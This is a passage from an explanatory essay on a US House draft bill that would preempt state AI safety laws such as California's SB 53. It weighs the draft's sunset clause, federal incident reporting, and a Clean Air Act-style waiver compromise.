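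OpenAI published its own federal blueprint two days before the draft appeared. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders that same week. The blueprint would put the substance of the state laws into federal law and preempt the states. This would save developers some duplicate work, but they would gain more from knowing that no state could adopt stricter rules.

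Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups have all opposed the House draft. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals for testing and controlling AI development.

Supporters of the draft can argue that it does more than ban state laws. It would give every large developer in the country the same duties, send incident reports to a much better-funded federal center, and return the states' powers if Congress failed to improve the law within three years. Opponents can reply that three years is a very long time in AI. SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when the attack on Hugging Face exposed gaps in its definition of an incident. California can close those gaps itself in 2027, but under the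 draft only Congress could change the definition.

A federal law could also set minimum duties and let states add to them. This would let states keep experimenting but wouldn't satisfy companies that want one set of rules. One compromise is the approach in the Clean Air Act, which lets California ask the federal government for permission to set stricter limits on car emissions. Other states may then choose California's limits or the federal ones, so carmakers never face more than two standards. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers at most two sets of duties and still let one state respond quickly to a new danger. But it would depend on federal consent, and in 2025 Congress revoked several of California's permissions.
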